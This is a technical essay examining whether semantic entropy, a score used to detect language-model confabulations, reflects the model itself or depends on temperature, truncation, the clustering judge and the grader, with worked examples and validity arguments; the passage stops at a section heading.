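# Is semantic entropy a property of the language model? Sampling settings, the clustering judge and circular validation

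## How semantic entropy is computed and where outside choices enter

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the answer to a question. To compute it, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The score is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread out. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, 2024) revised it and used it to flag confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer.

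The 2024 paper presents the score as an estimate of "the uncertainty the LLM has over the meaning of its generation". But computing the score requires choosing how to prompt the model, how to sample from it and how to decide that two answers mean the same, and different choices give different scores. This raises the question of how much of the score belongs to the model. The 2024 study also used one OpenAI model to group the answers and another to mark answers right or wrong. If those two models make the same mistakes, the evaluation could make the score look better than it is.

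### From tokens to meanings

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer $s$ gives the probability of that answer for the input $x$:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

So the model fixes a probability for every possible string of tokens, even though nobody could ever list them all.

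Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. Applied directly to strings it misleads, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two outcomes. Semantic entropy therefore first adds up the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning. Such a group is a semantic cluster, $c$, and the definition has two lines:

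$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", they have three different meanings, and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or 0.94 nats. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, the first two merge into one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats. The entropy changes only because two strings are judged to mean the same thing. Nobody would dispute that judgement here, but it is often harder to make.

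Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a function that maps each string to its meaning in the context of the prompt, and define semantic entropy as the entropy of the meaning of a randomly drawn answer. They usefully distinguish this quantity from any method of estimating it. But even the definition requires both a distribution over strings and a map from strings to meanings, and the model under study supplies only the distribution.

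### Sampling, clustering and estimating

Since nobody can sum over all strings, the practical method works from a sample.

First, the researcher samples several answers to the same prompt, usually ten, changing only the random seed, and records their token probabilities if they are available.

The next step is to cluster the answers by meaning. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. Another model, the clustering judge, decides this. It receives the question along with the answers because the word "Paris" alone entails nothing, while "Paris" as an answer to the question about France entails the full sentence. The first answer opens a cluster. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, in both directions, and adds it to a cluster if both checks return "entailment";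 otherwise the answer opens a new cluster. Ten answers need at most 45 such comparisons. Comparing with a single member is enough if any two answers that match a third also match each other. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge is not quite strict enough for this always to hold, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

The last step turns clusters into a number, and there is more than one way to do it. The main method of Farquhar and colleagues adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster $C_i$, then divides by the total over all clusters so that the shares sum to one:

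$$\bar P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(C_j \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i \bar P(C_i \mid x)\,\log \bar P(C_i \mid x)$$

This normalised estimator replaced the 2023 estimator, which averaged the negative log-probabilities of the clusters. OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that the change gave much better results (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post accompanying the 2024 paper).

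Their other estimator, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers. If ten answers fall into clusters of seven, two and one, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the score is 0.80 nats. It works on models that return only text, as GPT-4 did when the group ran its experiments, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it detected errors about as well. However, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that it underestimates the true value in small samples.

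### What length normalisation does

The probability of a string shrinks with every token, so a long answer can get a low probability even if the model gives each token a high one. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues replace the sum of the token log-probabilities with their average. This weights each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead of the probability of the whole string.

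An invented example shows how much the score can depend on the formula. Suppose the model gives two answers with different meanings. One has two tokens with probability 0.6 each, so the string has probability 0.36. The other has ten tokens with probability 0.8 each, so the string has probability 0.107. With plain string probabilities, the normalised estimator gives the short answer 77% of the weight, and the score is 0.54 nats. With length normalisation, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which the estimator must rescale because they add up to 1.4. The longer answer now gets more weight, and the score is 0.68. The discrete estimator counts each answer once and gives 0.69. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses the term "length normalisation" for a different formula, which divides the string's probability by its length. Taken literally, this penalises the long answer a second time and gives a score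 of 0.22.

The originators of semantic entropy claim little theoretical basis for length normalisation. They say it amounts to asserting that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, and Kuhn and colleagues note that this is sometimes false, since longer answers may really be less certain. Ciosek and colleagues call it a heuristic. Normalised weights are also no longer the probabilities with which the sampler draws the answers, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) observes about a related score. With these weights, the discrete and normalised estimators will therefore in general converge to different values as the sample grows. The 2024 paper remarks that the first converges to the second, but that argument requires the plain probabilities.

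In practice, length normalisation often helps considerably. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen scores on question-answering datasets and counted how often each ranked in the top three. Semantic entropy did so 56% of the time with length normalisation and 12.5% without it. But in *TokUR* (2025), length normalisation lowered the performance of two other uncertainty scores on mathematics problems, so it is not a correction to apply everywhere.

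### The choices someone has to make

At least six things come from outside the model's weights:

- The prompt. Ciosek and colleagues treat semantic entropy as always relative to a prompt, so this choice is at least visible in the formula, as part of $x$.
- The sampling temperature $T$, which divides the model's token scores before sampling. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it.
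- Truncation, which discards unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest; top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach $p$. The definition has no symbol for truncation or for temperature, though both alter the distribution the answers come from.
- The number of answers. It plays no part in the definition, only in the estimate.
- Length normalisation, and with it the choice of estimator.
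- The clustering judge, together with its own prompt or threshold. It stands in for the map from strings to meanings, and it makes mistakes.

The founding papers made these choices quite differently, as the table shows. The 2023 study used OPT, a family of plain pretrained models from Meta. The 2024 study used instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. DeBERTa is a small classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and Rouge-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

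| | Kuhn and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 2.7 to 30 billion parameters | LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct, Mistral Instruct, 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Questions | CoQA (with a passage to read), TriviaQA | TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open, SVAMP, all without passages |
| Prompt | CoQA: passage and earlier turns; TriviaQA: ten solved examples | An instruction to answer in one brief, complete sentence |
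| Sampling | Several temperatures; T = 0.5 gave the best results | T = 1, top-p 0.9, top-k 50 |
| Answers per question | Ten in the main results | Ten |
| Clustering judge | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 |
| Estimator | Average negative log-probability, with length normalisation in some cases | Normalised, with length normalisation; also discrete |
| Answer that gets graded | A separate one, from beam search | A separate one, drawn at T = 0.1 |
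| Correctness grader | Rouge-L above 0.3 against the reference | GPT-4, asked whether the answer means the same as the reference |

The two papers differ in almost every row of the table, so their results do not measure the same quantity on two sets of models. OATML adds that token-handling bugs made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

The settings also vary within the 2024 paper. For a test on short biographies by GPT-4, the researchers broke each biography into claims and generated questions that each claim might answer. They then pooled three fresh answers per question with the original claim and scored them with the discrete estimator. DeBERTa clustered the answers under a looser rule, which matched two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half the answers contained a phrase such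 as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the score to its maximum instead of calculating it from the clusters. That seems sensible, since three identical refusals would otherwise land in one cluster and lower the score.

The models in both papers are now old, but the method is still used, and its implementations vary more. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) keeps ten samples and an entailment judge. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) drops entailment and groups answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) have a cosine similarity above 0.75. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also clusters by distances between embeddings. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, extract a terse answer from each response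 before clustering, compute entropy from cluster frequencies, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of samples. They acknowledge that they are using the name for a variant that needs less computation. Two published figures for "semantic entropy" may therefore have been calculated in very different ways.

### How researchers validate the score

Uncertainty has no true labels to check a score against, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call a fundamental challenge for the field in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Researchers can more or less label whether an answer is right, so they check whether the uncertainty score is higher when the model errs.

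The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (The sentence defining it in the 2023 paper reverses the direction.) Suppose a model gets two questions wrong, with scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and two right, with scores of 0.5 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Scoring at chance gives 0.5, and scoring every wrong answer above every right one gives 1. Ties usually count as half, and they are common with discrete scores because ten answers can produce at most 42 patterns of cluster sizes.

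Semantic entropy does well on this measure. Kuhn and colleagues report 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA with their largest model. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, against 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering.

The semantic entropy score and the correctness label come from different answers. In the 2024 setup, the score is computed from ten answers sampled at T = 1, while GPT-4 grades an eleventh, sampled at T = 0.1 to stand in for the model's best attempt. AUROC also counts every error, including those that get low scores because the model learned something false and repeats it every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore read their figures as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations. That is plausible if most of the misses are such consistent errors, but we can't confirm this from the AUROC alone.

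A high AUROC also doesn't show that the score has picked up anything particular to the model. Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a signal for passing a question from a small model to a large one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, far better than a measure of problem difficulty did. But on a synthetic arithmetic test, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question matched semantic entropy almost exactly. A model's uncertainty ought to rise with difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the arithmetic scores carried no information about the model. Still, a score can have a high AUROC while tracking little more than how hard a question looks.

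The grader is another outside choice. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if it errs at random with probability $p$, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes $A(1-2p)+p$, so a 5% error rate would lower an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.76. Random errors of this kind affect all scores in the same way. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors correlated with the uncertainty score are worse, because they can favour one method over another. Such errors could arise when the same model serves as both clustering judge and grader.

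### Value, order and AUROC

Whether semantic entropy is sensitive to a setting can depend on whether we measure changes in the score for a question, the order in which the scores rank a set of questions, or the AUROC.

The numerical value of semantic entropy is the easiest thing to change. Kuhn's 0.94 nats becomes 1.36 bits if one takes logarithms to base 2, with no change to the model. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses base 2 and five answers, which gives a maximum of 2.32, almost the same as the maximum of 2.30 for ten answers in nats. Changing the base rescales every question's entropy equally, so the order of the questions and the AUROC stay the same. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples also preserves both, provided every question gets the same number of samples.

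Clustering can change how questions rank by semantic entropy. Suppose the model splits evenly between two meanings on a second question, which gives that question a score of 0.69. If the judge merges "Paris" with "It's Paris", the question about France scores 0.33 and ranks as the more certain of the two. If the judge keeps them apart, the France question scores 0.94 and ranks as the less certain, and no rescaling of the scores can undo that reversal.

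AUROC can change even when every semantic entropy score stays the same, because it also depends on how answers are graded. When Kuhn and colleagues replaced their Rouge-L rule with exact matching on CoQA, AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.675. On TriviaQA, the same replacement left AUROC at 0.828, although the share of answers marked correct fell from 51% to 39%.

A system that refuses every question whose semantic entropy is above a fixed threshold depends on the score's value, while one that refuses the most uncertain fifth of its questions uses only the ranking. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether a given score corresponds to a given rate of error. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures calibration separately.

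The order of the questions can also change while the AUROC stays the same. In the example with four questions, swapping the scores of the two wrong answers, 1.2 and 0.3, leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but reverses which of those two questions the model appears less sure of. If a study finds the same AUROC at two temperatures, it has shown that the score predicts errors equally well at both, but it still has to compare the scores question by question to find out whether the same questions scored high.

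## Three views of what the score describes

A new temperature or a new judge changes the score, and whether that matters depends on what one thinks the score describes. On the model-property view, the model has a certain amount of uncertainty about each question, semantic entropy estimates it, and the settings only add measurement error. On the settings-relative view, the score also describes the model, but only under stated settings, so a score reported without them is incomplete. On the pipeline view, the score describes the model, the sampler and the judge together, and it may predict errors without describing any state of the model.

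Researchers don't use these labels, and some write in ways that fit two of the views. But the views lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes a setting, so experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

### The model-property view

Farquhar and colleagues come closest to this view when they write that a low semantic entropy "shows that the LLM is confident about the meaning". One of their examples makes the idea plausible. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions are identical. Only the random seed differs, and it shouldn't affect the answer if the model has learned the fact.

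Their main evidence is that the score predicts errors better than the model does when asked directly. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of six models and five datasets, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether it had answered correctly. P(True) shows the model several of its own sampled answers, picks out the most likely one and asks whether it is true, usually after some solved examples. Its score is the probability the model gives to "true". Farquhar and colleagues take this to suggest that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued in 2022, but are not aware that they have this knowledge.

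The comparison with P(True) supports part of this. Both methods start from samples of the same model, so the spread of the answers seems to contain information about errors that is not used when the model judges its own answer. But an outside procedure is needed to extract that information, so its presence in the samples does not show that the model itself has access to it. The gap between the two methods may also be specific to the models of the time. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models.

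They also found stable results across models, with semantic entropy's average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. It isn't evidence about the settings, because the researchers changed the model but kept the sampler and the judge the same. They say only that they did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. They presumably mean its ability to detect errors, so the remark doesn't show whether the same questions scored high each time.

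One of their failed cases poses a problem for this view. LLaMA 2 Chat was asked when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three answers they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The judge put the year and the full date in separate clusters, and the method flagged a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues call the score erroneously high, which suggests that there was a correct one. Yet the judge had applied its rule properly, since the date entails the year but not the reverse. With the discrete estimator, these three answers score 0.64 nats if the judge separates them and zero if it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues respond that clustering takes context and judgement, since the exact day matters for some purposes and probably not for this one. That seems right, but it makes the correct score depend partly on what the person asking wants to know.

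Anyone who holds this view also has to account for questions with many good answers. A model that answers questions about France accurately may still name a different French city each time someone asks for one, and its semantic entropy will be high. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate this variation from variation caused by missing knowledge.

### The settings-relative view

A model's tendency to spread its answers over several meanings could be a disposition, meaning something that a thing would do under given conditions. Solubility is a disposition of sugar. Sugar dissolves easily in water and hardly at all in oil, and more of it dissolves in hot water than in cold, so a chemist who wants to be exact names the solvent and the temperature. Solubility is still a property of the sugar, which has it even when it is dry. For the model, the conditions would be the prompt and the sampling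 settings.

Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, don't discuss dispositions, but they supply a notation that suits this view. They treat the prompt, the answer and somebody's interpretation of the answer as one long sequence of tokens, and they arrange all possible sequences in a tree. Each branch carries the probability of the next token given everything before it. To define an uncertainty score, the analyst specifies:

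- A filter, which picks out the sequences that count, for example all complete answers to one fixed prompt.
- An objective, which compares two sequences and states how far they count as the same outcome. It can require identical wording, sort sequences into separate clusters, or grade their similarity.
- An estimation filter, which restricts the calculation to a manageable part of the tree, such as ten random samples.

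Computing semantic entropy then means fixing the prompt, keeping complete answers, clustering them by meaning and estimating the entropy by random sampling. Grading the answers' similarity instead of clustering them gives another family of scores.

To recover semantic entropy, the translation must sum over meanings rather than strings. Herbold and Lemmerich give every string the probability of its whole cluster and then rescale. In the example where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this gives weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 before rescaling. Summing over strings then gives an entropy of 0.86 nats instead of 0.33, because the meaning shared by the first two strings is counted twice.

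Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary. They also remark that, in terms of uncertainty, choosing another temperature effectively means using a different language model. Later they group decoding parameters with the model, and filters and objectives with the measurement. That division makes temperature part of what is measured and the clustering rule part of the measurement method.

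Herbold and Lemmerich mention two forms of truncation, top-k and nucleus sampling, as ways of generating text, and then use both as estimation filters. These uses needn't contradict each other. If a chatbot runs with top-k 50, its users only see text sampled from the truncated distribution, so truncation is part of what one wants to measure. But if an analyst truncates only to save work, discarding tokens introduces error into the estimate. Herbold and Lemmerich say that researchers have a limited understanding of how the two uses interact.

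The notation also allows settings that make the score uninformative. For example, clustering answers by their first letter gives a well-defined entropy that depends on the model but reveals almost nothing about its knowledge. Proponents of the settings-relative view need a reason to prefer some settings over others before they can use the score to draw conclusions about confidence.

### Is T = 1 without truncation a privileged setting?

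The best candidate is sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Before it produces probabilities, the network computes a number $x_k$ for each token, called a logit. The temperature enters when software turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose that at T = 1 two one-word answers with different meanings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.50 nats. At T = 0.5 the ratio of their probabilities rises from 4:1 to 16:1, and the entropy falls to 0.22. At T = 2 the ratio is 2:1 and the entropy is 0.64. If the probabilities are instead 0.92 and 0.08, top-p truncation at 0.9, the value in the 2024 study, discards the second answer and reduces the entropy from 0.28 to zero.

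Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that T = 1 with a top-p of 1 is the non-arbitrary choice. They argue that a network is trained to predict text at a particular temperature, typically 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones it learned, and other temperatures distort them. A top-p of 1 discards no tokens, so sampling at the training temperature draws each token with its learned probability.

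T = 1 stands out because training used that temperature. The number itself is arbitrary. If an engineer doubled every logit and sampled at T = 2, the output probabilities would not change, so anyone could build a different temperature into the network's last layer and call the result T = 1. The match with training seems a good reason to prefer one temperature for a plain pretrained model. It is a weaker reason for an instruction-tuned model, because instruction tuning can aim at something other than predicting text.

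Even for a pretrained model, the argument only identifies a distribution over text. Suppose half the documents on some subject repeat a myth and the other half correct it. A network that predicts these documents well should give each version a probability of about one half, so its semantic entropy will be near 0.69 nats. That value reflects how people write about the subject, and it could be the same even if the network could distinguish the true version from the false one.

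The proposal also settles only the temperature and the truncation. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities to "Yes" depending on whether the prompt is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" or "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Neither wording is more correct than the other. The training argument doesn't help to choose a clustering judge either.

T = 1 without truncation is a natural reference point for what a pretrained network has learned about text. Adopting it as a standard would also make published scores easier to compare, as standard conditions do in chemistry. But nobody has shown that the spread of answers at this setting equals the model's confidence, and the founding studies used other settings.

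### The pipeline view

The pipeline view starts from the premise that no setting is privileged, so each setting gives a different score and there is no reason to call any one of them the model's. Someone who holds this view can still accept every AUROC in the 2024 study. A system that refuses doubtful questions only needs a score that predicts errors, and its users don't need to know whether the information comes from the model, the judge or the interaction between them.

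Keeling and Street provide much of the philosophical support for this view, though they are sceptics and do not hold it themselves. They ask whether language models have credences, meaning psychologically real degrees of confidence in propositions, of the kind that help explain human behaviour. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual experimental techniques may fail to track them.

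One of those techniques is repeated sampling. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 answers to the question of who directed *Fight Club*, researchers infer a confidence of around 95%. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer 40%. Keeling and Street object that the user can change these frequencies by adjusting the temperature and truncation, whereas a credence would presumably be encoded in the weights. They think sampling at T = 1 without truncation removes this distortion. They still see no positive reason to believe that the frequencies reflect the credence, but they allow that someone may find one.

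They also look for a rule that would turn token probabilities into credences. They argue that adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", as semantic entropy does for the strings in a cluster, fails because models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for "yes" and "no" don't sum to 1. Dividing the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals would fix that, but it leaves out tokens such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of confidence.

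Semantic entropy has a similar problem, because answers can agree with each other without expressing confidence. If a model answers "Probably Paris" ten times, the answers form one cluster and the score is zero, the same as if it had answered "Paris" ten times. Ten answers of "I don't know" would also score zero without an override like the one in the 2024 study's biography test.

Entropy can also disagree with credence even if we treat the answer frequencies as credences. In an invented example with one-word answers, a model gives two answers to question A, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. On question B, it gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and ten others 0.02 each. The entropy is 0.67 nats for A and 0.96 for B, so B looks more uncertain, even though the model's most probable answer has a higher probability on B. This can happen because entropy summarises the spread over all the answers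 to a question, while a credence belongs to a single proposition. Anyone who says that the score measures the model's confidence has to specify which of the two they mean.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) name the link that Keeling and Street miss. They distinguish the probability that a model generates an answer, which comes from random decoding, from its credence that the answer is correct, which concerns the world. They call the assumption that the two coincide at the chosen temperature "sampling faithfulness", and they count the 2023 paper on semantic entropy among the works that usually rely on it without saying so.

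Matta and colleagues then tested a related score, SliCK, on a reasoning model from the Qwen family. SliCK samples 16 answers, clusters them by meaning and uses each cluster's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. On 1,500 factual questions at T = 0.5, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.825. But it did badly on a consistency test that used questions requiring two facts in sequence. They argue that a model should never be more confident about such a question than about its second half when the first fact is supplied. The scores broke this rule on 31% of the questions.

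Matta and colleagues conclude that current confidence scores can't be interpreted as coherent probabilities, but the 31% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With 16 samples, chance alone can reverse the order of two nearly equal confidences. More importantly, coherent probabilities can break the rule. If a model assigns high probability to the false claim that a certain author was born in France, it will confidently answer "the Seine" when asked which river runs through the capital of the author's native country. If it is then told that the author was born in Mongolia, it may coherently become much less confident about the river. Whatever the 31% shows, a high AUROC doesn't establish sampling faithfulness, because a score can separate right answers from wrong ones without equalling the model's credence.

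### Predicting errors and measuring confidence

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests in the 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can simply report the correlation, but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also defend that interpretation, since the test might measure academic ambition instead.

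To defend such a claim, the researcher needs what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a system of laws that connects the unobservable attribute to other attributes and to observable things. For example, if the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with how tense other students rate the test-takers, and theory may predict no correlation with social class. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports the interpretation of the test.

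The AUROC of semantic entropy corresponds to the correlation with sweating, and the statement that a low score shows confidence corresponds to the claim about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl write that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself. So there can be good evidence for inferring a likely error from a high score without good evidence for inferring the model's confidence.

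They also give more weight to successful predictions of very different kinds than to many predictions of similar behaviour. This makes the 30 combinations in the 2024 study weaker evidence about confidence, because they all test nearly the same prediction, that wrong short answers get higher scores than right ones. More varied tests might check whether the score falls when the model receives a relevant passage, or whether challenging the model makes it change its answer more often when the score is high.

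The history of the thermometer is more encouraging for the model-property view. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then gave more regular results than touch did, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. By then, people trusted it more than touch. Semantic entropy has passed the first stage, since it agrees fairly well with correctness labels, but there is still no theory that explains why the spread of samples at a given sampling temperature should measure confidence.

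Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, warn that every test is a "trait-method unit", because its scores reflect both the trait and the way of measuring it. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of drives in animals, the experimenter measured hunger and thirst with the same activity wheel. The two correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with its own repetition. When he measured hunger with the wheel and with an obstruction box, the correlation was only 0.48. Much of the variation in the wheel scores therefore came from the method of measurement.

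Campbell and Fiske say that separating a trait from a method requires at least two traits and two methods. Two scores computed from the same ten samples could agree simply because they share those samples. A better test would compare semantic entropy with a measure that doesn't use sampling, such as a probe of the model's hidden states, and would include a second attribute, such as how hard the question looks. Semantic entropy should then agree more closely with the other measure of uncertainty than with any measure of difficulty.

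### The argument from variation

A quick argument for the pipeline view is that the score can't be a property of the model, because it changes when we change the temperature or the judge while the model's weights stay the same.

The score can vary with the settings and still be a property of the model, just as solubility varies with temperature and is still a property of sugar. Leaving out the other settings, we can write the score as a function $SE(M, x, T, J)$ of the model, the prompt, the temperature and the judge. A new temperature gives a new value, so no single number holds at every setting. But once we fix the prompt, the temperature and the judge, the exact value depends only on the model. With the prompt and judge fixed, so does the whole curve of values across temperatures. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows for such a property, since they describe a construct in terms of how people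 who have it will act in a given situation, with a stated probability.

The comparison with solubility best suits the prompt, the temperature and the truncation, which are conditions under which the model produces its answers. The number of samples affects only the estimate. Changing the judge leaves the answers as they were and changes only which ones count as the same. If two judges differ in how finely they divide meanings, as with the year and the full date, both scores can be correct descriptions of the model's answers, but a score is wrong if the judge misreads an answer.

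However, the reply to the quick argument gives the model-property view very little support. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives the same answer to a given question, so nearly every question scores zero. At an extremely high temperature, all tokens become about equally likely and the answers turn into gibberish. The scores at both extremes are properties of the model under stated settings, but neither measures what the model is unsure about.

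Temperature can also change which question has the higher entropy. At T = 1, question B in the invented example had the higher entropy, 0.96 nats against 0.67 for question A. At T = 0.5, the total probability of the ten unlikely answers to B is close to zero, and B's entropy falls to 0.05, while A's falls only to 0.62. These are exact values, so measurement error can't explain the reversal. Anyone who says the model is more uncertain about B needs a reason for preferring T = 1.

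So a weaker conclusion still holds. Anyone who reads a single value as the model's confidence must show either that the setting doesn't affect what they infer or that they have chosen the right one. Cronbach and Meehl similarly conclude that if a passing influence changes people's scores a lot, this limits how far a result can reflect someone's typical behaviour.

They also describe a way to tell harmless variation from harmful variation. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, that counts against the test only if their schoolwork doesn't improve too. Likewise, a higher temperature may make the answers users receive both more varied and more often wrong, in which case a higher score reflects a real change. In the 2024 setup, though, the graded answer is always sampled at T = 0.1. Raising the temperature for the other ten answers can raise the score, but it can't make the graded answer less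 reliable.

### What each view predicts when a setting changes

The table gives the predictions for a change of sampler or judge, with the model and the questions held fixed.

| | Value of the score | Order of the questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-property view | May shift or stretch, like a change of units | Stays the same, apart from measurement error | Stays about the same, but falls if the new setting adds more error |
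| Settings-relative view | Changes, and does so again when someone repeats the experiment | May change, also repeatably | May rise or fall |
| Pipeline view | Changes | May change as much as it would with a different model | May stay high even if the order changes, or shift with the match between judge and grader |

A change in the score alone doesn't distinguish the three views, because all of them allow it. A stable AUROC is weak evidence for the model-property view, which requires it, while the other two only permit it. If questions that look hard get high scores at every temperature and account for most of the errors, the AUROC will be stable whether or not the score describes the model's confidence.

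The order of the questions is more informative, but it needs a baseline, because two runs at the same temperature will not rank the questions identically when each uses only ten random answers per question. If the model-property view is right, runs at two different temperatures should agree about as well as two runs at the same temperature, and both levels of agreement should improve as the samples grow. If the rankings from different temperatures still differ with hundreds of answers per question, the settings affect the order beyond random error.

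Such a result would fit both of the other views, and changing the judge is a better way to distinguish them. A researcher can give the same sampled answers to two judges, with the same instructions about what counts as the same meaning. On the settings-relative view, two competent judges should rank the questions in nearly the same order, with any differences traceable to mistakes. The pipeline view allows for larger differences, because each judge's knowledge and oversights are part of what produces the score. If changing the judge reorders the questions more than changing the model under study does, it would be hard to maintain that the score mainly describes the model.

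## How temperature and truncation change the score

Whether a new temperature preserves the order of the questions is one of the points on which the three views differ, and for simple cases we can work out the answer on paper. Suppose first that the model answers each question with a single token. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises each token's probability at T = 1 to the power $1/T$, and the software then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

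$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the example from Kuhn and colleagues, where Paris, Rome and London have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this gives:

| T | Paris | Rome | London | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.903 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.381 | 0.024 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.191 | 1.05 |

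As T approaches zero, the probability of Paris approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the three answers approaches one third and the entropy approaches 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

How fast the entropy changes depends on how unequal the answers are. Differentiating the entropy $H$ of the tempered distribution gives

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(\log p)}{T^3}$$

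where the variance is that of the original log-probabilities, with each answer weighted by its tempered probability $q$. A variance can't be negative, so if every answer is one token with its own meaning, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy. The slope is zero if all the answers are equally likely. It is steep if one likely answer competes with many unlikely ones.

### Why the order of the questions can reverse

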